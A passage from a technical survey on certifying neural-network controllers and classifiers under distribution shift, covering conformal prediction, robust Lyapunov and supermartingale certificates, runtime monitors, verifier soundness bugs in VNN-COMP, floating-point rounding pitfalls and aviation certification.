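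Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They argue that a counterexample is still informative, because an engineer can look at it and see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. But if the generator never learned to produce heavy snow, a successful proof does not cover heavy snow, and an engineer cannot tell this from the result.

### Returning a set of answers

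Conformal prediction guarantees that a set of labels contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, rather than guaranteeing the accuracy of a single label. The engineer sets aside labelled examples for calibration and gives each a score for how badly the network's output fits the correct label. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th-smallest score. For a new input, the program returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

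If the new case comes from the same distribution, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds for any network, although a poor one returns large sets of labels.

The argument no longer holds when the data distribution shifts. Suppose 80% of the calibration photographs were taken by day and 20% by night, and the prediction sets miss the correct label for 5% of day photographs and 30% of night photographs. The overall miss rate is 10%. If half of the new photographs are taken at night, the overall miss rate rises to 17.5%.

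Weighting the calibration examples can correct this. Day photographs have become 0.625 times as common and night photographs 2.5 times as common, so the program weights each example by the matching factor. It then raises the threshold until the weighted miss rate is 10%. The full method also gives the new input a weight. The correction requires that the weights be right and that the relation between inputs and labels stay the same. It fails for kinds of input that are absent from the calibration data, such as snow, because no finite weight can make up for missing examples.

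An engineer who doesn't know the weights may still be able to put an upper bound on them. If no kind of case becomes more than 2.5 times as common, misses can't become more than 2.5 times as common either. Setting the threshold for a 4% miss rate on the calibration data then keeps the rate at or below 10% after any such shift. This worst-case correction requires less knowledge than weighting but produces larger sets.

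### Nobody knows the radius in advance

Almost every guarantee in this section assumes a bound on the size of the future shift. If a certificate covers a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 and the real shift is 0.2, the certificate does not apply. The engineer also has to guess the kind of shift. Sinha et al., Bai et al. and Kumar et al. all assign an infinite distance to a change of label, so a set of photographs with more lorries and fewer cats is infinitely far from the original. Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of harm, since a harmless change of colour can move an image much farther than an adversarial attack does.

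An engineer can estimate the distance between the old and new distributions by collecting new data. This works well for a single state variable. The engineer sorts 1,000 old starting states and 1,000 new ones, pairs them in order and averages the gaps. Four times as much data halves the sampling error. In d dimensions, with d above 2, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples. With the 26 dimensions estimated for CIFAR-10, halving the error takes about 67 million times as much data.

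Without labels, the best pairing might match an old example of a cat with a new example of a dog, which makes the estimate too low for certificates that forbid changes of label. An engineer who has labels can measure accuracy on the new data directly and doesn't need a certificate for that shift. The estimate also describes only a shift that has already begun. I think the estimate is more useful as an alarm for systems with few variables than as the basis for a guarantee.

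The other reply is to report the guarantee as a function of the radius, as Kumar and colleagues do for certified accuracy, so that the engineer can read off how large a shift the system tolerates. Bai and colleagues estimate, but do not guarantee, the share of the original accuracy that remains at each radius. In the running example, suppose the total distance per run averages 1.2 and the specification allows 1.5. With L = 2, the starting states can shift by 0.15 before the guarantee fails, provided they all stay within 1.43 of the target.

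Whether a shift of 0.15 is likely is still a matter of judgement, but past records can help. The margin is comfortable if the starting states have never shifted by more than 0.02 from one month to the next, but thin if they once shifted by 0.12.

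## Guaranteed control when noise, plant or images shift in distribution

A distribution shift can affect a controller in three places. The noise acting on the plant may follow a different distribution from the one the engineer assumed. The plant's parameters may differ from their assumed values, as when a heavier load makes deviations grow faster. Sensor readings, such as camera images taken in fog, may be unlike those in training. In the running example, the three places are the push w added at every step, the growth factor a in x⁺ = ax + u, and the reading from which the controller computes u.

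If the growth factor a can be anything from 1.1 to 1.3, a worst-case proof certifies only starting states with |x| < 3.33. Yet a run from x = 4 converges for most values of a in that range, so a probability of convergence is more informative here.

### A growth factor drawn once per run

Suppose the growth factor a is uniformly distributed over [1.1, 1.3] across runs and constant within each run. With the clipped controller, a run from x = 4 converges if 4 < 1/(a − 1), which means a < 1.25. Three quarters of the range lies below 1.25, so the run converges with probability 75%.

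If every factor rises by 0.01, the range becomes [1.11, 1.31] and the probability drops to 70%. The new distribution lies at Wasserstein distance 0.01 from the old one, but others at the same distance lower the probability far more. An adversary who may move the factors by 0.01 on average gains nothing by moving a factor of 1.12 slightly, or by moving one that already exceeds 1.25. The most efficient plan is to raise the factors just below 1.25 to exactly 1.25.

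The original distribution has density 5. Moving every factor within s of the threshold therefore costs

∫₀ˢ 5t dt = 2.5s².

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives s = 0.063. The adversary then moves 5s, or 31.6%, of all runs, and only 43.4% still converge.

| Wasserstein distance | Converge if every factor rises equally | Converge under the worst distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 74.95% | 71.8% |
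| 0.001 | 74.5% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 70% | 43.4% |
| 0.056 | 47% | about 0% |

An equal rise of r has an effect of 5r, while the worst distribution has an effect of √(10r). The guarantee is therefore proportionally most pessimistic for the smallest shifts. At a distance of 0.0001, the worst distribution has 63 times the effect of the equal rise.

The worst distribution puts almost a third of all runs at the exact value where the controller starts to fail. There is no reason to expect wear or manufacturing tolerances to concentrate runs there, although someone choosing the loads deliberately might. If the engineer knows that no single factor can move by more than 0.01, the worst case is 70% again.

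### Lyapunov functions built from samples

Engineers rarely know the distribution of a plant's parameters and may have only a few measurements. Long, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Lyapunov Function Search Under Uncertainty*, start from N samples of an unknown parameter vector ξ. They look for a function V whose rate of change V̇ satisfies, at every state x except the target,

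P( V̇(x, ξ) + ε‖x‖² ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − β.

This chance constraint requires V to fall with probability at least 1 − β under every distribution within Wasserstein distance r of the samples.

To make the constraint tractable, they replace it with a stricter one, which requires the average over the worst share β of cases to be at most zero. If β is no larger than 1/N, that share amounts to at most one sample, and the condition becomes

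max over samples ξᵢ of [ V̇(x, ξᵢ) + ε‖x‖² ] + (r/β)·s(x) ≤ 0,

where s(x) is the most that V̇ can change per unit of change in a parameter. The adversary uses the same tactic as before. It spends the whole budget r on a share β of cases, so each of them can move by r/β. With β = 0.1, an average shift of r counts tenfold.

Suppose that in the running example β = 0.1, r = 0.002, and the largest of nine measured growth factors is 1.22. The proof then has to allow for a factor of 1.24, which shrinks the certified region from |x| < 4.55 to |x| < 4.17.

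For polynomial plants, a sum-of-squares program can find V and prove the condition. For other plants, Long and colleagues train a neural network V to satisfy the condition at sampled states. No verifier checks the remaining states, so the neural version isn't a certificate.

They tested both versions on a polynomial plant with two state variables, using nine samples and β = 0.1. They then drew 5,000 parameter vectors from distributions other than the one that produced the samples. For the first of two test cases, the table gives the share of draws for which V failed to decrease somewhere.

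| V and test distribution | Ignoring uncertainty | Using the samples | Also allowing for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, uniform | 14.28% | 11.78% | 0.02% |
| Polynomial, normal | 12.14% | 8.30% | 5.24% |
| Neural, uniform | 31.80% | 1.82% | 0.00% |
| Neural, normal | 16.66% | 6.24% | 3.22% |

Allowing for a shift helped in every row, but the proof doesn't cover these results, so the low failure rates are only experimental evidence. The samples came from normal distributions with means 5 and 3, and the normal test distributions had means 4 and 1. The test distributions were therefore at least 3 away from the sampling distributions in the distance the method uses, which is far outside the ambiguity set of radius r = 0.25.

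The chance constraint also does not limit how much V can rise in the remaining cases. This matters if new noise enters the plant at every step, because V could then fall slightly on nine steps out of ten and rise sharply on the tenth.

### Certificates for noise at every step

A certificate for noisy plants can rule this out by bounding the average change in V. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, use a ranking supermartingale. This is a function V that is never negative and satisfies

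E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state outside a target set, where E is the average over the noise and ε is positive. V may rise on individual steps. If the loop never leaves the target set once inside, every run converges to that set with probability 1. The average time to get there is at most V(x₀)/ε steps, and the probability of needing t steps or more is at most V(x₀)/(εt).

In the running example, let the noise be +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and let the target set be |x| ≤ 0.4. The expected value of V = |x| falls by at least 0.2 per step from every state between 0.4 and 4. A run starting at 4 therefore takes at most 20 steps on average to reach the target set, compared with nine steps without noise.

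When V is a neural network, no formula gives the average of V(x⁺) over the noise. Lechner and colleagues split the range of the noise into small cells and use interval arithmetic to bound V(x⁺) from above on each cell. Weighting these bounds by the cells' probabilities and adding them gives an upper bound on the average. Averaging random samples would be easier but would give only a statistical estimate.

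They check the condition at the points of a grid, with a safety margin that covers the states in between. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, each grid point has to satisfy

E[V(x⁺)] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the plant and the controller. Moving the state by τ changes V(x) by at most L_V·τ and changes V at the next state by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)·τ, so K is the sum of the two coefficients of τ. In the running example, K is 1.2 × 1.7 + 1 = 3.04. With an average decrease of 0.2, τ must be below 0.066, and about 60 points cover the states from −4 to 4. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

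Lechner and colleagues proved convergence with probability 1 for a noisy pendulum and a noisy linear plant with a limited action, each with two state variables. Their method assumes that the loop never leaves the target set once it has entered, so an engineer has to establish this separately.

### Reaching the target before the wall

Stronger noise can make a guarantee of probability 1 impossible. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, certify instead that a run reaches the target without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least p. The function V must never be negative and must meet three further conditions:

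- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, the average of V falls by at least ε per step wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p).

The proof uses the classical inequality that if a non-negative quantity never rises on average, its probability of ever reaching λ times its starting value is at most 1/λ. V starts at no more than 1 and must reach 1/(1 − p) for the system to enter the unsafe set, so the probability that the system ever enters it, however long it runs, is at most 1 − p.

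Suppose the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Runs start within |x| ≤ 2, the target is |x| ≤ 1.2, and states with |x| ≥ 4 are unsafe. V = |x|/2 meets the conditions and equals 2 at the unsafe boundary, so it proves a probability of at least 50%. V = x²/4 also meets them and equals 4 at that boundary, which proves at least 75%. A cubic V would prove at least 87.5% if it met the conditions, but its average rises near x = 4. Following the branches by hand from x = 2 gives a true probability of about 93%.

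The shape of V therefore determines how much an engineer can prove, and the aim of training is to find a good shape. Žikelić and colleagues trained V and the controller together and certified probability bounds of 93.3% for a system with two state variables, 92.1% for a noisy pendulum and 90.4% for a task with obstacles. Training a function for reachability alone and deriving a safety bound from it afterwards gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks, and no result on the third.

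They also started from poorly trained controllers. No proof succeeded while the controller was frozen. Retraining it along with V produced certificates of 96.7% and 80.9% for two of the three tasks, but still none for the pendulum. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also trained the controller and certificate together, and reached a threshold of 95% on four continuous-time systems.

### When the noise distribution is wrong

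The supermartingale proofs of Lechner and Žikelić assume that the noise distribution is known. Suppose the push of +1 in the last example is slightly more likely than the push of −1. V = x²/4 meets the conditions only while the probability of +1 is below 53.3%, whereas V = |x|/2 meets them up to 60%. At 55%, V = |x|/2 still proves the 50% guarantee, but V = x²/4 no longer proves the 75% guarantee, even though a run from x = 2 still succeeds about 90% of the time.

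An engineer can calculate such a margin in advance. Shifting the noise by a Wasserstein distance of r raises the average of |x⁺| by at most r. Since the average of |x| falls by at least 0.2 per step, the 50% guarantee holds for every noise distribution less than 0.2 away from the assumed one, even if the distribution changes from step to step. Raising the probability of +1 from 50% to 60% is a shift of exactly 0.2, so this margin is the best possible.

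### Replacing the camera with a generator

An image generator like those used to certify classifiers can also stand in for a controller's camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. The network receives 128 grey pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed formula converts these estimates into a steering angle.

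The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables representing everything else that changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128. The positions and headings were divided into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. These bounds and the plant's equations were used to find every cell the aircraft could enter next.

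The aircraft provably stays on the runway if it starts within 10 metres of the centre line with a reasonably small heading error. The analysis is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edges and points outwards, probably because the aircraft has no room to turn. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a region near the centre line and stops changing after 16 seconds. The set is then invariant, so this guarantee has no time limit.

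The verifier allows the latent variables to change arbitrarily from one step to the next, so the proof holds for any distribution over the images the generator can produce. It may not hold if the distribution shifts to include other images.

Katz and colleagues measured this gap by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. For the generator they used, the worst mismatch was a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line. Another generator, trained differently, seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have left out the views with a dash.

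The measurement is limited because its "true" images came from a flight simulator, covered only 200 metres of one runway, and were also used to train the generator. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables, because the generator often produced flawed images at the extremes. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two other simplifications that made the analysis tractable. The images were reduced from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey, and a small network imitated the larger generator.

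### Finding a bound on the shift

These guarantees need some limit on the shift, and conformal prediction can derive one from recorded runs. In the running example, an engineer could take 99 runs and record the largest gap between the measured next state and the model's prediction in each run. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its largest gap is no greater than the 96th-smallest of these with probability at least 96%. The certified set |x| ≤ 4 tolerates disturbances of up to 0.2, so if the 96th-smallest gap is at most 0.2, a new run that starts in the set stays there with at least that probability. The engineer has to treat each run as one sample, because the errors within a run depend on each other. The worst-case correction for conformal prediction under a bounded shift also applies here.

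*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) bounds the loss of a learned controller over a run of fixed length. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the expected loss on new cases by the training loss plus a penalty that grows as the learned distribution over controllers moves away from one chosen before training. The paper adds a term for distribution shift between training and use, measured in Wasserstein distance. This term depends on how strongly the closed loop amplifies disturbances. For linear plants, the method gives a tractable optimisation problem.

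The controller can also limit the shift. An adaptive controller estimates the difference between the plant and its model as it runs, and compensates for it. *L1-DRAC* (2025) shows that such a controller can keep the distribution of the true state within a Wasserstein ball around the model's, whose radius the engineer can compute in advance. The method needs no samples from the true distribution. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) uses this ball to plan safe motion in an uncertain environment. The guarantee covers every step at which the planner finds a feasible plan, but it doesn't ensure that one will always exist. Compensation also needs spare control action, which the clipped controller doesn't have at x = 4.

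### Monitors that bet against the certificate

A monitor checks the certificate's conditions while the machine is running. Without noise, a single step can reveal a violation. If the true growth factor is 1.3, the state moves from x = 4 to 4.2, so V = |x| rises and the monitor raises an alarm. By then no controller could stop the state from growing. From x = 2, the state moves to 1.6 instead of the predicted 1.4. V still falls, so the monitor raises no alarm, but comparing the state with the prediction would reveal the wrong growth factor immediately.

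With noise, V can rise by chance on any step, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) does this with a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it sets a stake λ between 0 and 1. After the step, it computes a score W that is at least −1 and averages at most zero while the certificate's condition holds, then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW. No betting strategy can make wealth grow on average while the condition holds. By the inequality behind the reach-avoid proof, wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm at 20 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the machine.

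In one example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back 0.01 with probability 1/4. The certificate requires its distance to the target to fall by 0.005 per step on average. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. The expected multiplier is exactly 1 when the certificate is right.

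If a slope raises the probability of slipping to 1/2, wealth typically grows by about 10% per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If the probability rises only to 0.3, even the best fixed stake needs about 470 steps to reach 20. The certificate's condition is false in both cases, but at 0.3 the robot still moves forward on average, so an alarm doesn't mean it will fail to arrive.

Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the stake: weighting all past scores equally, favouring recent ones, or favouring those from nearby states. They simulated 50 runs for each change to the plant.

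| Change to the plant | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, recent scores | Alarms, nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Using scores from nearby states helps when the condition fails in only part of the state space, because equal weights average those failures with steps on which V falls faster than required. Detection can still be slow, with a median delay of 3,043 observations for the 8% heating loss. On learned controllers under altered dynamics, the monitor that used nearby states raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs, compared with about 11% for the other two. Some of the runs without an alarm may have contained no violation, but this can't be confirmed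 because the exact average change in V was known only for simpler systems like those in the table.

The 5% limit applies only to false alarms. Missed violations have no such limit unless the engineer knows how large the violation is and how long it lasts, so a long period without an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the response to an alarm, such as overriding the controller or repairing the certificate, to future work.

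## What must hold for a certificate to be true of a deployed system

When a verifier reports "verified", it has reached a conclusion about mathematical objects. An engineer who wants to conclude that a real machine is stable needs five premises:

1. The verifier is sound.
2. The deployed code computes the function that the verifier analysed.
3. The plant model, with its stated error, contains the real plant.
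4. The stated set contains the conditions that the machine meets.
5. The certified property is the one that the engineer wants.

If a premise fails, the machine may still be stable, but the proof no longer shows it. An engineer who is 95% sure of each of the five premises, but doesn't know how their failures are related, can be only 75% sure that all of them hold.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

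At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect result in the main track. Ladner and colleagues report these totals:

| Program | Incorrect results | Benchmarks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | most of those it entered |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | encoded 3-SAT problems |
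| ACT | 10 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | an image generator |
| CORA | 1 | encoded 3-SAT problems |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The penalty totals combine two kinds of error. A program may claim a proof that another program refutes with a valid counterexample, or it may claim a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. Only the first kind is a false proof. Agate, an unfinished program by a single developer, received 18 penalties on a benchmark of 21 properties, eight of which other programs proved. If those proofs are right, at most 13 properties were false, so at least five of Agate's penalties were for claiming violations without a valid counterexample. Because the totals include both kinds of error, NeuralSAT's 94 penalties are only an upper limit on the false proofs that the competition caught. Other false proofs may have gone unnoticed because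 no program found a counterexample.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) reduce this blind spot in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept a planted counterexample only if it survived AutoAttack and a PGD search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, which left 206. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly.

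Three established verifiers reported properties as proven even though the planted counterexamples violate them. One network used average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its average. When α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT branched on this network's units, both wrongly reported proofs of all nine properties that had planted counterexamples. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported proofs on 29 of 30 problems across three other networks. Marabou's developers suspect its interaction with an outside solver, but the cause is unknown.

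The pooling error came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. The library computed bounds as if the pooling window always moved by its own width, so the bounds were wrong, without warning, when the window moved by a different distance. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence if they share code, because they can also share its bugs.

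No verifier returned a wrong result on the fully connected ReLU networks, which most resemble the controllers in the Lyapunov proofs. This is encouraging, but many of these problems were too hard to solve in the 100 seconds allowed, and a verifier that times out returns no result that could be wrong.

The competition's version of the benchmark has also improved. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a program could have scored well by never claiming a proof. In 2026, five programs each proved 14 of the 60 properties.

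### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A sound verifier can still check the wrong condition. In DITL, the earlier Lyapunov method, the proof for a six-variable aircraft was meant to cover every state in which the largest variable had a size between 0.1 and 1. This would have excluded only one millionth of the box of states in which every variable has a size of at most 1. Yang and colleagues found that the code applied the lower limit to the smallest variable instead, so it skipped every state in which any variable was below 0.1 in size. Those states make up 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the box and include every state in which the aircraft is nearly level.

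A standard language for properties prevents some mistakes of this kind. The first version of VNN-LIB, the format used in the competition, had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the parsers differed in small ways. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. But it could not have detected DITL's error, because a condition on the smallest variable is well formed, and finding such an error requires someone to compare the formula with the intended property.

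### Proofs that a small program can check

One way to establish the first premise would be to prove the verifier itself correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a large library running on several platforms. Alternatively, the verifier can output its proof for a much simpler program to check.

Take the earlier network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the claim that f never reaches 1.1. The first unit is always active, so the proof needs only two cases:

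- If the second unit is inactive, then x ≤ 0, and a counterexample needs x + 1 ≥ 1.1. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≥ 1.1, which is false.
- If the second unit is active, a counterexample needs (x + 1) − x ≥ 1.1, which again gives 1 ≥ 1.1.

Finding the right cases and multipliers may take hours for a large network, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

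*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added such proofs to Marabou. The checker tests the contradiction at the end of each branch in the tree of cases. If rounding has made a branch's proof invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning. A second solver can then redo only that branch.

This shifts the trust to the checker. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) therefore rewrote it in a language with a built-in theorem prover and proved the underlying mathematics, including Farkas' lemma. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates*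 (2025) proposes a format that doesn't depend on one verifier and whose multipliers are fractions, so a checker can work without rounding.

The proofs can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) cut their size by 37% to 82% on average and the checking time by 30% to 88%, while the verifier ran 7% to 20% longer. A larger limitation for control is that these formats cover only piecewise-linear networks. A Lyapunov condition for a pendulum also contains a sine, so its proof would need additional kinds of checkable steps. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal.

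### The function on paper and the function on the chip

Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. Above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, it can represent at most every second whole number, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

A controller can hide this in its weights. Consider

u = −0.7·ReLU(x + 16,777,216) + 0.7·16,777,216.

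In exact arithmetic, this formula equals −0.7x for every state the plant could plausibly reach, so it stabilises the running example. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum inside the unit rounds to 16,777,216 for every reading between −0.5 and 1, and the output is zero. Any small deviation then grows by 20% a step. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would correctly prove that the formula stabilises the plant, even though the deployed controller does not stabilise it.

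Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit such differences. They searched for inputs to an existing network that violate a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks whose weights cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must account for rounding in both the network and the verifier itself, by modeling it either exactly or conservatively.

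Modelling floating-point arithmetic exactly requires knowing the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 is 16,777,216, while 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) is 16,777,218. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore compute different functions from the same weights, so a proof about one processor and software library may not hold for another.

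Ordinary controllers don't have weights like these, and a conservative bound on rounding error is enough for a controller with some stability margin. If rounding changes the action by at most δ, the loop with u = −0.7x settles within 2δ of the target, so an error of a millionth hardly matters. The engineer still has to prove that δ is a valid bound. Classifiers have less protection, since even a tiny error can change the label of an input near a decision boundary.

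Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so in such borderline cases a proof and a refutation could both count as correct. For example, the claim that 1.2x − 1 stays below 3.80005 for all x up to 4 is true, because the maximum is 3.8. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 4.0001 gives 3.80012 and counts as a counterexample.

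Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the program still gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used against another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference computation also rounds, so the rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but they may not hold for every implementation.

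### Delay, weak motors and wear

Besides the disturbances that robust Lyapunov proofs can cover, a real plant has delays and worn parts.

Suppose every action in the running example arrives one step late. Near the target, the loop becomes

x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t − k·x_{t−1}.

Its solutions behave like powers of a number z with z² = 1.2z − k. For k above 0.36, both roots have size √k, so the gain must now be below 1 instead of 2.2. With k = 1.2, which gave the tightest band around the target when the sensor was slightly wrong, the deviation now grows by almost 10% a step. With k = 0.7 the loop still converges, but starts far from the target can be lost:

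| Departure from the model, with k = 0.7 | Loop recovers from \|x\| below |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Actuator limit 0.85 instead of 1 | 4.25 |
| Growth factor 1.24 instead of 1.2 | 4.17 |
| Actions one step late, none on the first step | 4.17 |
| Weaker actuator and faster growth | 3.54 |
| All three | 2.86 |

A certificate for |x| ≤ 4 still holds with either the weaker actuator or the faster growth alone, but not with both together. An engineer who checks one source of error at a time can therefore count the same margin against both errors.

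Differences between the model and the deployed system can be added to the model. A one-step delay adds the previous reading as another state variable, which makes the proof harder but doesn't require a different kind of proof. For actuator limits, the model only needs values that match the hardware. Yang and colleagues note that three earlier methods certified a pendulum whose motor could exert more than eight times the maximum torque from gravity. Their own method certified a pendulum whose motor could exert only a third of gravity's maximum torque. The earlier certificates would not apply to a pendulum with the weaker motor.

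Wear is harder to handle because a model that is accurate on the day of the proof can become inaccurate later. In the running example, the set |x| ≤ 4 remains invariant until the actuator has lost 20% of its strength. If the actuator loses 2% of its original strength a year and nothing else changes, the certificate holds for ten years. A certificate therefore needs a maintenance schedule that includes measuring the quantities it relies on.

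### Staying inside the stated set

A machine can leave the certified set even if the proof is correct, for example while its computer restarts. From a deviation of 1, the uncontrolled plant in the running example reaches 3.58 after seven steps, 4.30 after eight and 5.16 after nine. A certificate for |x| ≤ 4 therefore covers a restart of up to seven steps from that deviation. After nine steps, no controller could bring the plant back.

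A controller that measures the full state can check at every step whether V(x) is below the certified level, and switch to a backup if it isn't. The quadrotor with a lidar sensor can't run this check, because its certified set also depends on its estimation error, which is unknown. The proof considers only errors of up to 5 centimetres in the estimated height.

A box, which sets a range for each input, can't describe changes such as fog or variation in camera images, so the engineer has to rely on a guessed limit on the shift or on a runtime monitor.

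### The property that was proved

Some certified properties are weaker than their names suggest. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network that finds objects in photographs counts as robust if at least one of its bounding boxes still identifies the right object after the image changes. A network could satisfy this property and still report several objects that aren't there.

The same can happen in control. The certificate for the lidar quadrotor proves that the quadrotor settles at a constant height. Its horizontal position isn't among the variables, so the proof would still hold if the quadrotor were flying towards a wall. Asymptotic stability also doesn't limit how long convergence takes. In the running example, a trajectory starting at 4.99 converges, but the controller takes 33 steps to come off its limit.

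Engineers can specify a stronger property, such as a minimum rate of convergence or an invariant set without walls, but it is hard to notice what a specification is missing, and a verifier does not detect such omissions.

### What a hardware test adds

Yang and colleagues illustrate their certificates with simulated runs. A simulation can expose a bug in the verifier or in the controller's code, but if it uses the same equations as the proof, it can't reveal that those equations are wrong. Running the controller on the physical machine tests all the premises at once.

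An engineer needs about 300 independent random tests, all successful, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and the tests must resemble real use. Tests near the edge of the certified set are more informative about the model, and the engineer can use the certificate to choose where to run them and predict the results. For example, the model predicts that the state will move from x = 4 to 3.8. A measured value of 3.96 would show that the growth factor is 1.24, or that something else is wrong by the same amount, and the machine could still recover from that state.

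### Mathematical certificates and aviation approval

Regulators use "certification" differently, to mean a legal decision that a product may enter service. A proof can be part of the evidence for that decision, but regulators must also judge whether the model, operating conditions and requirements are right.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a learned component. EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint report on the use of formal methods for this purpose in April 2023. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have a joint committee on machine learning in aviation.

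For some networks of practical interest, the proof is already the easy part of certification. A VNN-COMP benchmark from Collins uses networks that estimate the remaining service life of a mechanical component, and seven programs settled all 62 of its problems in 2026. An applicant with such a network would still have to show that the properties are the right ones and that the deployed code matches the network in the proof.
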